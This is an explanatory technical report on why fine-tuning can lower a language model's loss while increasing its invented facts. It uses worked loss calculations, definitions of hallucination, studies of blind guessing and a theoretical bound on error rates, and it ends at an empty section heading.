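# Why fine-tuning can lower a language model's loss and raise its rate of invented facts

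## Background: what fine-tuning trains and what counts as an invented fact

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, usually to adapt it to a task or field. People who fine-tune models track the loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions get closer to the training text. The loss can fall a long way while the model gets worse at stating facts.

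In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Hosen (2025) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, to advise students on studying abroad. The training data was 2,274 student–adviser conversations generated by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Over three passes through the data, the training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.34, which looks normal. But on a question about Harvard Medical School, the tuned model generated the false claim that the school "requires all applicants to submit GRE scores". The original model's answer to the same question named the correct exam, the MCAT, and added that applicants do not need the GRE.

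An AI judge that did not know which model was which scored the original and tuned models differently on accuracy for 18 of 50 test prompts, and the original scored higher on 16 of them. Hosen checked the most sensitive of these against official sources and found four confident errors from the tuned model where the original made none. Four hand-picked cases cannot establish an error rate, but all four favor the original.

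### From next-token probabilities to a loss

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text such as whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after the context "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". To generate text, a program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and repeats the process.

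Pre-training adjusts the model's parameters, over a very large body of text, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. Facts enter the model by the same route as grammar. One of the textbook's examples is a sentence about the author of "A Room of One's Own", whose ending is easier to predict for a model that has picked up Virginia Woolf's name. The result of pre-training is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then continues the same kind of training on chosen prompts and chosen answers, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. (Hosen's starting point was not a base model in this strict sense, since its developer had already tuned it to follow instructions.)

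Both stages normally minimize the cross-entropy loss. In its general form this compares two whole probability distributions, but lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) work out why it becomes simple here. The correct distribution is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for everything else, so every term but one drops out, leaving minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. For a prompt $x$ and a reference answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is the average of that quantity:

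$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before position $t$, and the log is the natural one. Suppose the prompt asks which test Harvard Medical School requires and the reference answer is "The MCAT.", counted for simplicity as three tokens, with these made-up probabilities:

| Reference token | Model's probability | Minus log |
|---|---|---|
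| The | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| MCAT | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The average loss is 0.57, and most of it comes from "MCAT", the fact token, which carries the factual content. If the reference answer had been "The GRE." and the model had given its tokens the same three probabilities, the loss would also have been 0.57, because the formula includes nothing about medical schools. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the training target as "a plausible continuation of the text, not a true one".

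Perplexity, $e^{L}$, expresses the loss $L$ on another scale. A loss of 0.57 gives a perplexity of 1.77, which is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 1.77 tokens at each step. In Hosen's run, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 1.4, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the next training token rose from about 36% to 71%. The model became better at predicting text that Gemini had generated.

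Training loss is this average on the examples the model is learning from. Validation loss is the same average on examples that the developer keeps out of training. If training loss keeps falling while validation loss rises, the model is probably memorizing its examples and getting worse on new ones. This warning is useful, but developers usually take both sets from one dataset, so both share its faults. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, built an extreme case with chest X-rays, choosing images so that the diagnosis always coincided with the way the technician had taken the picture. Their classifier reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images with the same coincidence and about 40% on test images without it. Hosen's training and held-out conversations both came from Gemini. The tuned model's answers resembled the held-out references more closely than the original model's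 did, but they were less reliable.

### Scoring a text and generating one

To compute the loss, a program gives the model the earlier tokens of a reference text at each position, a practice called teacher forcing, and records the probability the model assigns to the next reference token. The model generates no text during this process. In use, there is no reference text, and the model continues from the tokens it has already generated.

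In the MCAT example, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.25 to "MCAT" and 0.55 to "GRE" after "The". A program that always picks the most probable token will output "The GRE." every time. A program that samples in proportion to the probabilities will output "MCAT" in about a quarter of its answers. The loss on the reference text is 0.57 in both cases. A wrong token also becomes context for the rest of the answer, so the model may well go on to explain what GRE score the applicant needs.

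The wording of an answer also doesn't show how much probability the model assigned to it. "The GRE." reads just as flatly at 0.55 as at 0.99. Calibration concerns the probability, not how assertive the answer sounds. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to its answers roughly match how often those answers are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. A calibrated model can still be wrong nearly all the time. If it has learned nothing about a person's birthday and spreads its probability over 365 dates, almost any date it outputs will be false.

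The model could instead abstain, which means declining to state a fact, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Abstention also affects comparisons between models, because a model that states few facts has few chances to get one wrong. Hosen counted non-answers for that reason and found two in 50 from the original model and one in 50 from the tuned one, so abstention does not explain the original's better record.

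### Three failures with one name

"Hallucination" is the usual word for false output from a language model, and it covers failures that call for different repairs.

Fine-tuning can make a model lose a fact it had. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) calls this factual forgetting. In its illustration, a model learns during fine-tuning that "Bergadena", a made-up place with a city-like name, is in Greece, and afterwards gives wrong answers about real cities such as Milan. Establishing such a loss requires comparing the model with its version before fine-tuning. Hosen's GRE error looks like a loss of this kind because the original model answered correctly, but a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model reliably knew something. A stricter standard is to ask the question repeatedly and count the fact as known only if the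 model consistently answers correctly.

A model can also guess at a fact it never learned, as with the birthday. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that, when asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, praises its collection of novels. This can happen without fine-tuning having damaged anything the model knew. Restoring the original weights would correct the model's error about which country Milan is in, but not its invented answer about Storyhouse.

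Contradicting a supplied document is a different kind of error, because the right answer is in the prompt. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short news item in which a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, but the model writes in its summary that the company exceeded them. An answer can also contradict the document while being true about the world. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a model that answers "Paris" when the user asks where the Games took place according to the document.

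### Truth and grounding

The Olympics example illustrates the difference between a statement's truth and its factual grounding, which is the support it has in what the model has reliably learned or in a source the user supplied. A statement can be true without being grounded, or the reverse, though people easily confuse the two.

Suppose a model that has learned nothing about an obscure chemist correctly gives the chemist's birthday as 12 March. On another attempt, it would probably give a different date. A test that only marks answers right or wrong gives the first answer full credit. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) classes such correct answers as hallucinations because no training example supports them.

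Hosen's adviser provides an example of the opposite case. The tuned model stated that international students in Australia become eligible for Medicare, the public health scheme, after at least six months. They are generally not eligible, and must hold private cover as a condition of their visa. Hosen found the same mistake in the training data, where one answer says students become eligible after more than 12 months. The model had learned the false premise from that data, though it may have invented the six-month figure itself. In a random sample of 40 training answers, a single AI judge found a clear factual error in 11, or 27.5% (95% interval: 16% to 43%).

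The GRE claim is harder to classify. The closest example Hosen reports in the training data is an answer that invents entry requirements for a data science degree that Harvard Medical School does not offer. That answer could have taught the model to make up requirements for the school, but it is not a source for the GRE claim.

### Which definition a study uses

Liu and colleagues trace how the meaning of "hallucination" changed. In early work on machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for any passage the source did not support, whether or not the passage was true. Many later authors use it for a fluent statement that is false about the world. The last two definitions can conflict. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address.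 A summarization researcher may call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering would call it correct.

Studies of fine-tuning and factual error have narrower differences in what they count, but these still change the results. Kaplan and colleagues count incorrect answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood, whatever the model knew beforehand. They also discuss another definition, output without grounding in the training data or prompt, and note that their mathematical result covers both because they assume the training data has no errors. Hosen's data does have errors, so the two definitions classify some outputs differently. Bang and colleagues define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input, and treat truth about the world as a separate matter, which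 they call factuality.

The table below applies these definitions to four answers from a model that was given no document. The last column follows the definition used in the rest of this report, in which an invented fact is a specific false statement, presented as true, that nothing in the model's knowledge or prompt supports.

| Answer | Kaplan and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Invented fact |
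|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan is in Greece, from a model that used to have it right | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A wrong birthday for someone the model never learned about | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The right birthday, by luck | no | no | yes | no: true but ungrounded |
| The Medicare claim, learned from a false training answer | yes | yes | no | no: an inherited error |

Inherited errors harm users as much as invented ones, but they need a separate count because the way to fix them is to correct the dataset. A developer who mistakes them for inventions may spend weeks adjusting the training method. Contradictions of a supplied document also need their own count, because scoring them requires the document.

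The hallucination rate depends a good deal on how it is defined. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it gets 9 of those 60 wrong, and on the other 40 it gives 30 wrong answers and abstains on 10. By the definition of Kaplan and colleagues, the hallucination rate is 9 in 60, or 15%. Kalai and colleagues count every plausible falsehood, which makes the rate 39 in 100, or 39%. If 4 of the 9 newly wrong answers repeat mistakes in the training data, those 4 are not invented, so 35 of the 100 responses are invented facts.

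## What a loss figure says about facts, and what it leaves out

The hallucination rates above come from people reading a model's answers and checking them, whereas loss is calculated only from the probabilities the model assigns to reference text. Whether a lower loss indicates better factual accuracy depends on the texts scored, the tokens that dominate the average, and the text that came before each token.

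### One wording out of many

The loss measures agreement with a particular text, so a true answer in other words can score badly. Suppose the reference answer is again "The MCAT." One model would nearly always reply "Applicants need the MCAT." It gives "The" a probability of only 0.05 as an opening, but then gives "MCAT" 0.95 and the full stop 0.90. Its average loss is 1.05 nats (the nat is the unit of a loss that uses the natural log). The second model, from the earlier example, gives "GRE" a higher probability than "MCAT" after "The", so it tends to name the wrong exam, yet its loss is lower, at 0.57.

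Fine-tuning soon removes the first model's penalty because a dataset's habits of phrasing recur in thousands of its answers. Some of the early fall in a typical loss curve probably comes from the model learning those habits. Loss is computed the same way for true and false claims in the reference answers, so a model that fitted Hosen's dataset perfectly would have reproduced its errors.

A reference answer can also be true and still require knowledge that the model lacks. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in 3,468 crowd-sourced examples into single claims. For each claim that required knowledge, another AI model wrote five questions, and the base model Qwen3-4B answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if the model gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. About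 a fifth of the claims failed this fairly lenient test. Training lowers the loss on those claims too, and when the model does not know a fact, it lowers the loss by guessing.

### A few fact tokens in a long average

Most tokens in an answer carry no facts. The figures below are illustrative. A reference answer has 40 tokens, three of which are fact tokens, and a program scores the answer before and after fine-tuning.

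| | Number of tokens | Loss per token before | Loss per token after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 37 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Fact tokens | 3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| All tokens (average) | 40 | 1.34 | 0.84 |

The average loss falls by more than a third and perplexity drops from 3.8 to 2.3, so the run would look successful. But the probability of each correct fact token falls from about 5% ($e^{-3}$) to 0.7% ($e^{-5}$), and the chance of sampling all three correctly in sequence falls from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 3 million.

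The three fact tokens add 6 nats to the total loss, and the 37 ordinary tokens would offset that if each improved by just over 0.16 nats, much less than they did here. The model in this illustration was already unlikely to state the facts correctly, but the average loss can also fall when a model forgets facts it knew well. If the loss on each fact token had started at 0.1 nats (a probability of 90%) and ended at 2.1 (12%), the average would still have fallen, from 1.12 to 0.62.

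Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a general version of this for a wide class of language models. They used the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model copies a very long string of zeros correctly and with high confidence. If the string is long enough, changing one digit to a 1 barely alters the model's output probabilities, so the model outputs all zeros again and gets the copy wrong. The error raises the loss at only one position. The proof assumes that the software never lets a probability reach zero, so this increase has an upper limit, and its effect on the average loss per digit approaches zero as the string gets longer.

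They then tested this on a small model trained only to copy and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, using a string of zeros and the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the losses on the two converged, while the probability of correctly copying the string ending in 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer. The proof concerns very long strings rather than 40-token answers, but a birth year in a long biography is much like that final digit.

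Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to how well models use long inputs. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to averaging over all tokens, which obscures the few that depend on understanding the document.

### Scoring after a correct prefix

*Controllable AI* (2026) lists two practical advantages of teacher forcing, which always supplies the correct earlier tokens. It keeps training stable, and it lets a program compute all positions at once because the model doesn't have to generate the earlier tokens first. But the loss then never includes the consequences of the model's own mistakes. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

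For facts, the correct prefix can also act as a hint. In the Hugging Face forum post *Hallucinations after fine tuning data augmentated dataset even with low loss*, a user describes fine-tuning a model with 1 billion parameters on the numbered legal statements of a Brazilian public body. The training loss was low, yet the model gave the content of a different statement when asked for Statement 47. The post does not establish why, but teacher forcing is a likely explanation. Once the prefix contains the opening words of Statement 47, a model that has memorized the statements can easily predict the rest. Only the model's predictions of the first few tokens show whether it has connected the number 47 with the right text, and those tokens make up a small part of the average loss.

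*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a smaller model with the larger one it was trained to imitate, on tasks that combine images and text. The study used 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens. It added up the difference between the two models' probabilities at each position, once with the reference text as the prefix and once with the smaller model's own output. The gap between the two totals widened as the responses got longer. These totals measure disagreement with the larger model, not false statements. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that a model whose output drifts away from anything in its training data will inevitably hallucinate. That is plausible for some answers, but the measured gap doesn't establish it.

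A developer's blog post, *Fine-Tuning Llama 3.2 3B on Medical QA*, gives an anecdotal example of a model generating invented facts while its loss looked healthy. The developer trained the model on patient–doctor conversations and clinical reference text. Over two passes through the data, the loss on held-out examples fell from 2.474 to 2.275 and stayed close to the training loss. The developer then asked the model five test questions. In some answers it started a list and kept extending it, eventually adding invented symptoms and a nonexistent drug called "artuzofloxacin". The loss had measured only how well the model predicted lists from the dataset, where the earlier items were real and each list had an end.

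The generation settings are a serious confound. The developer had set the software to forbid any repeated sequence of three tokens, so the model could not close a list with a phrase it had already used. The repair changed the data mix, the trained layers, the number of passes and the generation settings all at once, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The repaired model still listed beta-blockers among first-line drugs for hypertension, although the developer had marked the earlier model down for recommending a beta-blocker.

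### Questions the dataset does not contain

A model can predict a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with small models trained from scratch, so they knew exactly which facts were in each model's training data. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, covering birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. After training on the biographies, the models predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy.

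Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. After full fine-tuning, the models answered almost perfectly about the people in the fine-tuning data, but their accuracy on the other half averaged 9.7% in the basic setup. Most of the correct answers were birth dates (33% accuracy), which always came directly after the person's name in the biographies. Larger models and up to 1,350 passes through the biographies did not solve the problem.

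To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. Early in the text, a classifier could identify the person's employer only about 2% of the time. Immediately before the employer's name, it almost always could. The model had apparently linked the employer to the facts that came before it in the biography, such as the birth date and the university, rather than to the person. The low loss on the biographies therefore depended on preceding text that is missing when a user's question supplies only the name.

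Varying the training text fixed most of this problem. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the held-out people rose from 9.7% to 96.6%. Mixing the questions into the original training also raised accuracy, to 86.6%, even with one biography per person. Current models learn well-known facts from many differently worded pages, so the problem should be smaller for facts about famous people than for facts in a company's internal documents, which may state each one only once.

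In this experiment, the choice of validation set determines whether the failure is visible. Questions about people left out of the fine-tuning data would have revealed it immediately, but biographies or extra questions about people in the fine-tuning data would not have.

In a newer test, Veličković and colleagues trained a model to report whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, using strings of up to 16 digits, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On held-out strings of the same lengths, copies with lower loss tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, meaning that higher loss tended to accompany higher accuracy, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses. This is a toy task with no facts in it, but developers face the same problem when they choose a validation set, because loss on data from the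 training source is informative about similar data but can mislead about other data. In one run on a real instruction dataset, Kaplan and colleagues avoided relying on validation loss by testing facts separately after every pass through the data, and saw accuracy fall from a peak of 86.9% to 79.5%.

### The case for cross-entropy

A statistician might object that all this is unfair to cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. If token $k$ comes next with probability $p_k$ and the model gives it $q_k$, the expected loss at that position is

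$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

and no choice of $q$ makes this smaller than $q = p$. The rule is also severe on confident errors. Giving the correct token a probability of 10% costs 2.3 nats, 1% costs 4.6 and 0.01% costs 9.2, with no upper limit as the probability approaches zero.

The objection is correct as far as it goes. Veličković and colleagues work through a simple case in which a model chooses between two answers, always with the same confidence $c$, and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. Its loss is then $-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$. Three made-up models show how this behaves:

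| Confidence | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 85% | 0.70 |

The overconfident model has by far the worst loss, although it is right more often than the model in the middle row. A model with complete confidence has infinite loss if it is wrong even once. The model whose confidence matches its accuracy has the best loss, as it should under a proper scoring rule. But a user who sees only the top answer would be better off with the first model.

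Cross-entropy penalizes confident error if the program computes it on the right tokens and prompts. In the 40-token illustration, the loss on the fact tokens rose from 3.0 to 5.0, a clear warning that was hidden only by averaging with the other 37 tokens. A developer can report the loss on fact tokens separately, including for people absent from the model's training data, as *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) does, and some training methods change how those tokens count toward the loss. But the true probabilities $p$ in the formula describe the reference texts. If a third of the dataset's answers name the wrong exam, a model minimizes its expected loss by giving the wrong exam a probability of one third.

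Selecting the right tokens also takes care. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compared pairs of nearly identical sentences and calculated how much of the difference in perplexity came from the words that mattered. In one task, those words sometimes accounted for the entire difference. In another task, on stereotypes, they accounted for up to half of it, and the full stops also contributed.

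### Loss and answer quality in practice

Early instruction-tuning projects found the opposite mismatch, in which answers improved while the loss got worse. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts for 16 passes to develop InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Validation loss was lowest after one pass, but further passes improved both human ratings and the scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

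In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Perplexity on 2,000 held-out answers from the Stack Exchange forums rose during training, but so did the quality of the model's answers, as graded by ChatGPT. The researchers chose by hand which version of the model to keep, using 50 prompts.

Neither project measured factual accuracy. The human raters in the first gave their preferences, and ChatGPT in the second graded helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. A rater can easily prefer a fluent answer that contains an invented date. The two projects do establish that the usual practice of stopping at the lowest validation loss doesn't always keep the best pass, and later work on facts has to be read with that in mind.

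*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) introduces FACTOR, a benchmark that tests factual accuracy directly. Each item contains the opening of a document, the true sentence that follows and three false versions of that sentence with small edits, such as 1987 in place of 1985. A model passes an item if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token. Across models from three families, perplexity and FACTOR accuracy correlated strongly, so loss is a useful rough guide to accuracy. But the two measures ranked some pairs of models differently. On Wikipedia text, GPT-J-6B had a slightly lower, and so better, perplexity than OPT-66B (7.4 against 7.6) but a lower accuracy (53.5% against 57.7%).

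Muhlgay and colleagues then let both models write freely from the point where the true and false sentences diverged, and checked the results by hand. Among continuations that addressed the fact at all, 24.8% of GPT-J's were true, compared with 38.8% of OPT-66B's. The models' losses differ by less than 0.03 nats, although OPT-66B is eleven times the size of GPT-J. Models with nearly equal losses can therefore differ greatly in factual accuracy. The comparison doesn't rule out a link between larger improvements in loss and better accuracy.

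FACTOR also supports the statistician's objection, because it uses the same log-probabilities as the loss. It extracts more information about facts from them by comparing a true sentence with false ones that are otherwise almost identical, so the effects of style and grammar largely cancel out. But ranking sentences is easier than writing them. On items where OPT-66B ranked the true sentence first, only 46.6% of its relevant free continuations stated the fact correctly.

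More recent studies also find that loss is a weak basis for choosing between models. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) produced many variants of a 1-billion-parameter model and tried to predict which would do best after fine-tuning on tasks that included answering factual questions from memory. Perplexity was not enough to predict this reliably, and the study's alternative measures cut the prediction error rate by more than half.

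In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a different use of a model, drawing many answers and keeping the best. This works only if the model gives good answers enough probability. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the model's average fit to the data improved steadily through training, but the share of good answers with far too little probability sometimes grew. Lower cross-entropy could even accompany worse results. Their explanation is that an average reveals little about the tail of a distribution, where rare facts lie.

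A loss-based figure has predicted results well in one case. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports that, across many base models and datasets, fine-tuning on data with lower perplexity for the base model consistently led to larger gains on benchmarks. Because this perplexity is measured before fine-tuning, it can help a developer choose a dataset, but it can't show which facts the model lost during training.

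## Why guessing gives the lowest loss on facts the model does not know

A fine-tuning dataset usually includes answers that the model could not have produced from what it learned in pre-training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call such examples unfamiliar and argue that a model can lower its loss on them without learning any of the answers. It only has to learn how common each answer is among the unfamiliar examples, and then predict the answers with those probabilities whatever the question. Their name for this prediction is a "blind guess", and they define it as

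$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i,\, s_i)\in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P(y), s_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its reference answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P(y)$ does not depend on $x_i$, so it assigns the same probabilities for every question. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the loss is lowest when these probabilities match the frequencies of the answers.

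Suppose every unfamiliar question asks where some obscure person was born, and the correct answers are Portugal (40%), Chile (30%), Kenya (20%) and Nepal (10%). A model that spreads its probability evenly over 200 countries has an average loss of ln 200, or 5.30 nats, if each country counts as one token. If it learns to predict the four countries in the right proportions, its loss falls to

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 1.28$$

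The model still hasn't learned where any particular person was born. A program that always picks the model's most probable answer will output "Portugal" every time and be wrong 60% of the time. One that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities will be wrong 70% of the time. Validation loss also falls to 1.28 if the held-out questions have the same mix of answers, so it doesn't reveal that the model is guessing.

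Other ways of answering have a higher loss. Giving Portugal 99% and dividing the rest among the other 199 countries gives a loss of 5.94, which is higher than the loss from the even spread. Moving half of the probability to "I don't know" raises the loss from 1.28 to 1.97, because none of the reference answers is "I don't know". Yet a program that picks the most probable answer would then abstain every time and state nothing false.

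With enough passes through the data, a model can memorize the individual answers and push its training loss below 1.28. Memorizing them doesn't help it predict the answers for people who are missing from the dataset.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would give its blind guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta, on several versions of a dataset that differed only in their answers.

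They first measured familiarity by giving the base model a few solved examples followed by the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, they called a question unfamiliar if the model's loss on the correct letter was above 0.36 nats, which means the model gave that letter a probability below about 70%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, they sampled 12 answers and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. These standards are loose, since a trivia question that the model answers correctly five times out of 12 counts as unfamiliar even though the model clearly has some knowledge of the answer.

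In the MMLU experiment, half of the training questions were familiar to the model and half were unfamiliar. In one dataset, A, B, C and D were the correct answer equally often. In the other, the familiar questions had the same even mix, but the correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both tuned models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even mix moved toward 25% for each letter, while the model trained on the skewed mix moved toward 50% B and 50% C. On the skewed dataset's unfamiliar questions, splitting the probability between B and C gives a loss of 0.69 nats, half the 1.39 nats from splitting it among all four letters, but it reflects no more knowledge of the subjects.

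For TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues compared three sets of answers:

| Answers in the training data | Result on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the correct answer for the rest | More and more abstentions |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | A mix of answers and abstentions that did not change with familiarity |

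The random version, the control, contained as many abstentions as the version that targeted unfamiliar questions, so frequent training on "I don't know" answers does not by itself teach a model when to abstain. The targeted version worked on questions outside the training data, which means the model had some internal signal of unfamiliarity and fine-tuning had linked abstaining to it. In the version with only correct answers, training would have linked the same signal to guessing.

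The MMLU result is more direct evidence for the formula because it compares predicted probabilities with the frequencies in the data. The TriviaQA experiment only sorted answers into correct, incorrect and abstaining, so it can't establish that the wrong answers followed those frequencies. Most real questions also contain clues. Even if a model has learned nothing about a person, the wording of the question can indicate whether the answer is a year or a city, so the model's guess will usually be of the right kind. Kang and colleagues say their account describes entirely unfamiliar questions and leaves partly familiar ones for later work. They found supporting results with another model, Mistral 7B, and in training with rewards.

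### From judging a statement to generating one

The blind guess describes only what a model tends to do. A theoretical argument gives a minimum for how many false statements a model must make, even if the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in the 2025 paper that the earlier birthday example comes from, and a revised version appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

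The argument starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. All training texts are valid, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in $E$.

The next step is a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and the other half are errors, drawn evenly from $E$. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task without further training. The rule is to accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and otherwise to reject it. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

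$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term is $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts that the rule accepts, and $\hat p(T)$ and $p(T)$ are the total probabilities of those texts under the model and the training distribution.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake separately. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the task's items, but the rule accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice that share. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

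The rule can also reject valid texts. If these texts have a total probability of $p(B)$ in the training distribution, they add $p(B)/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. By the definition of $\delta$, the model's total probability for all rejected texts must be within $\delta$ of $p(B)$. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and the model gives each a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must go to errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

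For questions with answers, the proof uses the ratio of the largest number of valid answers to any question to the smallest number of possible errors on any question. A birthday question has two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 possible errors, so the ratio is only about 0.55%.

Suppose users ask about 100 people equally often. The model assigns probability 1 to the correct birthday for 80 of them and has no information about the other 20, none of whom was born on 1 January. The training text always gives the date. The table compares three ways the model could handle the 20 unknown birthdays. It counts each date as one token and averages the loss over all 100 people.

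| Prediction for the 20 unknown birthdays | Loss (nats) | False answers when sampling | δ | Minimum from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for 365 dates | 1.18 | 19.9% | 0 | 19.5% |
| 99% on 1 January, the rest spread evenly | 2.10 | 20.0% | 19.8% | none |
| 99% on "I don't know", the rest spread evenly | 2.10 | 0.2% | 19.8% | none |

The even spread gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects all 20 correct dates. Those dates are a fifth of the valid half of the task, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10%. The minimum error rate is twice that minus 0.55%, or 19.45%, which is very close to the model's true error rate.

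In the other two rows, $\delta$ is so large that the theorem gives no minimum error rate. The model that nearly always abstains makes almost no errors, but its loss is far higher than that of the model that guesses evenly. The 1 January model has the same high loss and is nearly always wrong about these people, so a large $\delta$ allows a low error rate but does not guarantee one.

### Why lowering the loss keeps δ small

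The theorem matters in practice because training with cross-entropy pushes $\delta$ toward zero. To see why, multiply the model's probability for every text in $T$ by a factor $s$, then divide all the probabilities by their new total so that they again add up to 1. The expected loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(T)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 - \hat p(T) + s\,\hat p(T)\bigr)$$

The slope of this curve at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, and its size is $\delta$. If the slope isn't zero, a small change in $s$ will lower the loss, so the model is not at a minimum. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end up with a small $\delta$ if training goes well.

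In the birthday example, the abstaining model has a slope of about 0.2. It gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% on questions that the training text always answers. Reducing the probabilities above the threshold by a tenth, then rescaling each question's probabilities separately, would lower the average loss by about 0.02 nats. Continuing to lower the loss this way requires moving probability from "I don't know" to dates, nearly all of which are wrong.

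A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, because it only requires the model's total probability to match the training distribution at one threshold. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions as evidence that base models are calibrated in practice. The model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pre-training and less well after reinforcement learning. The model only had to choose among four letters, so this is indirect evidence about models that write their own answers.

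### Facts seen only once

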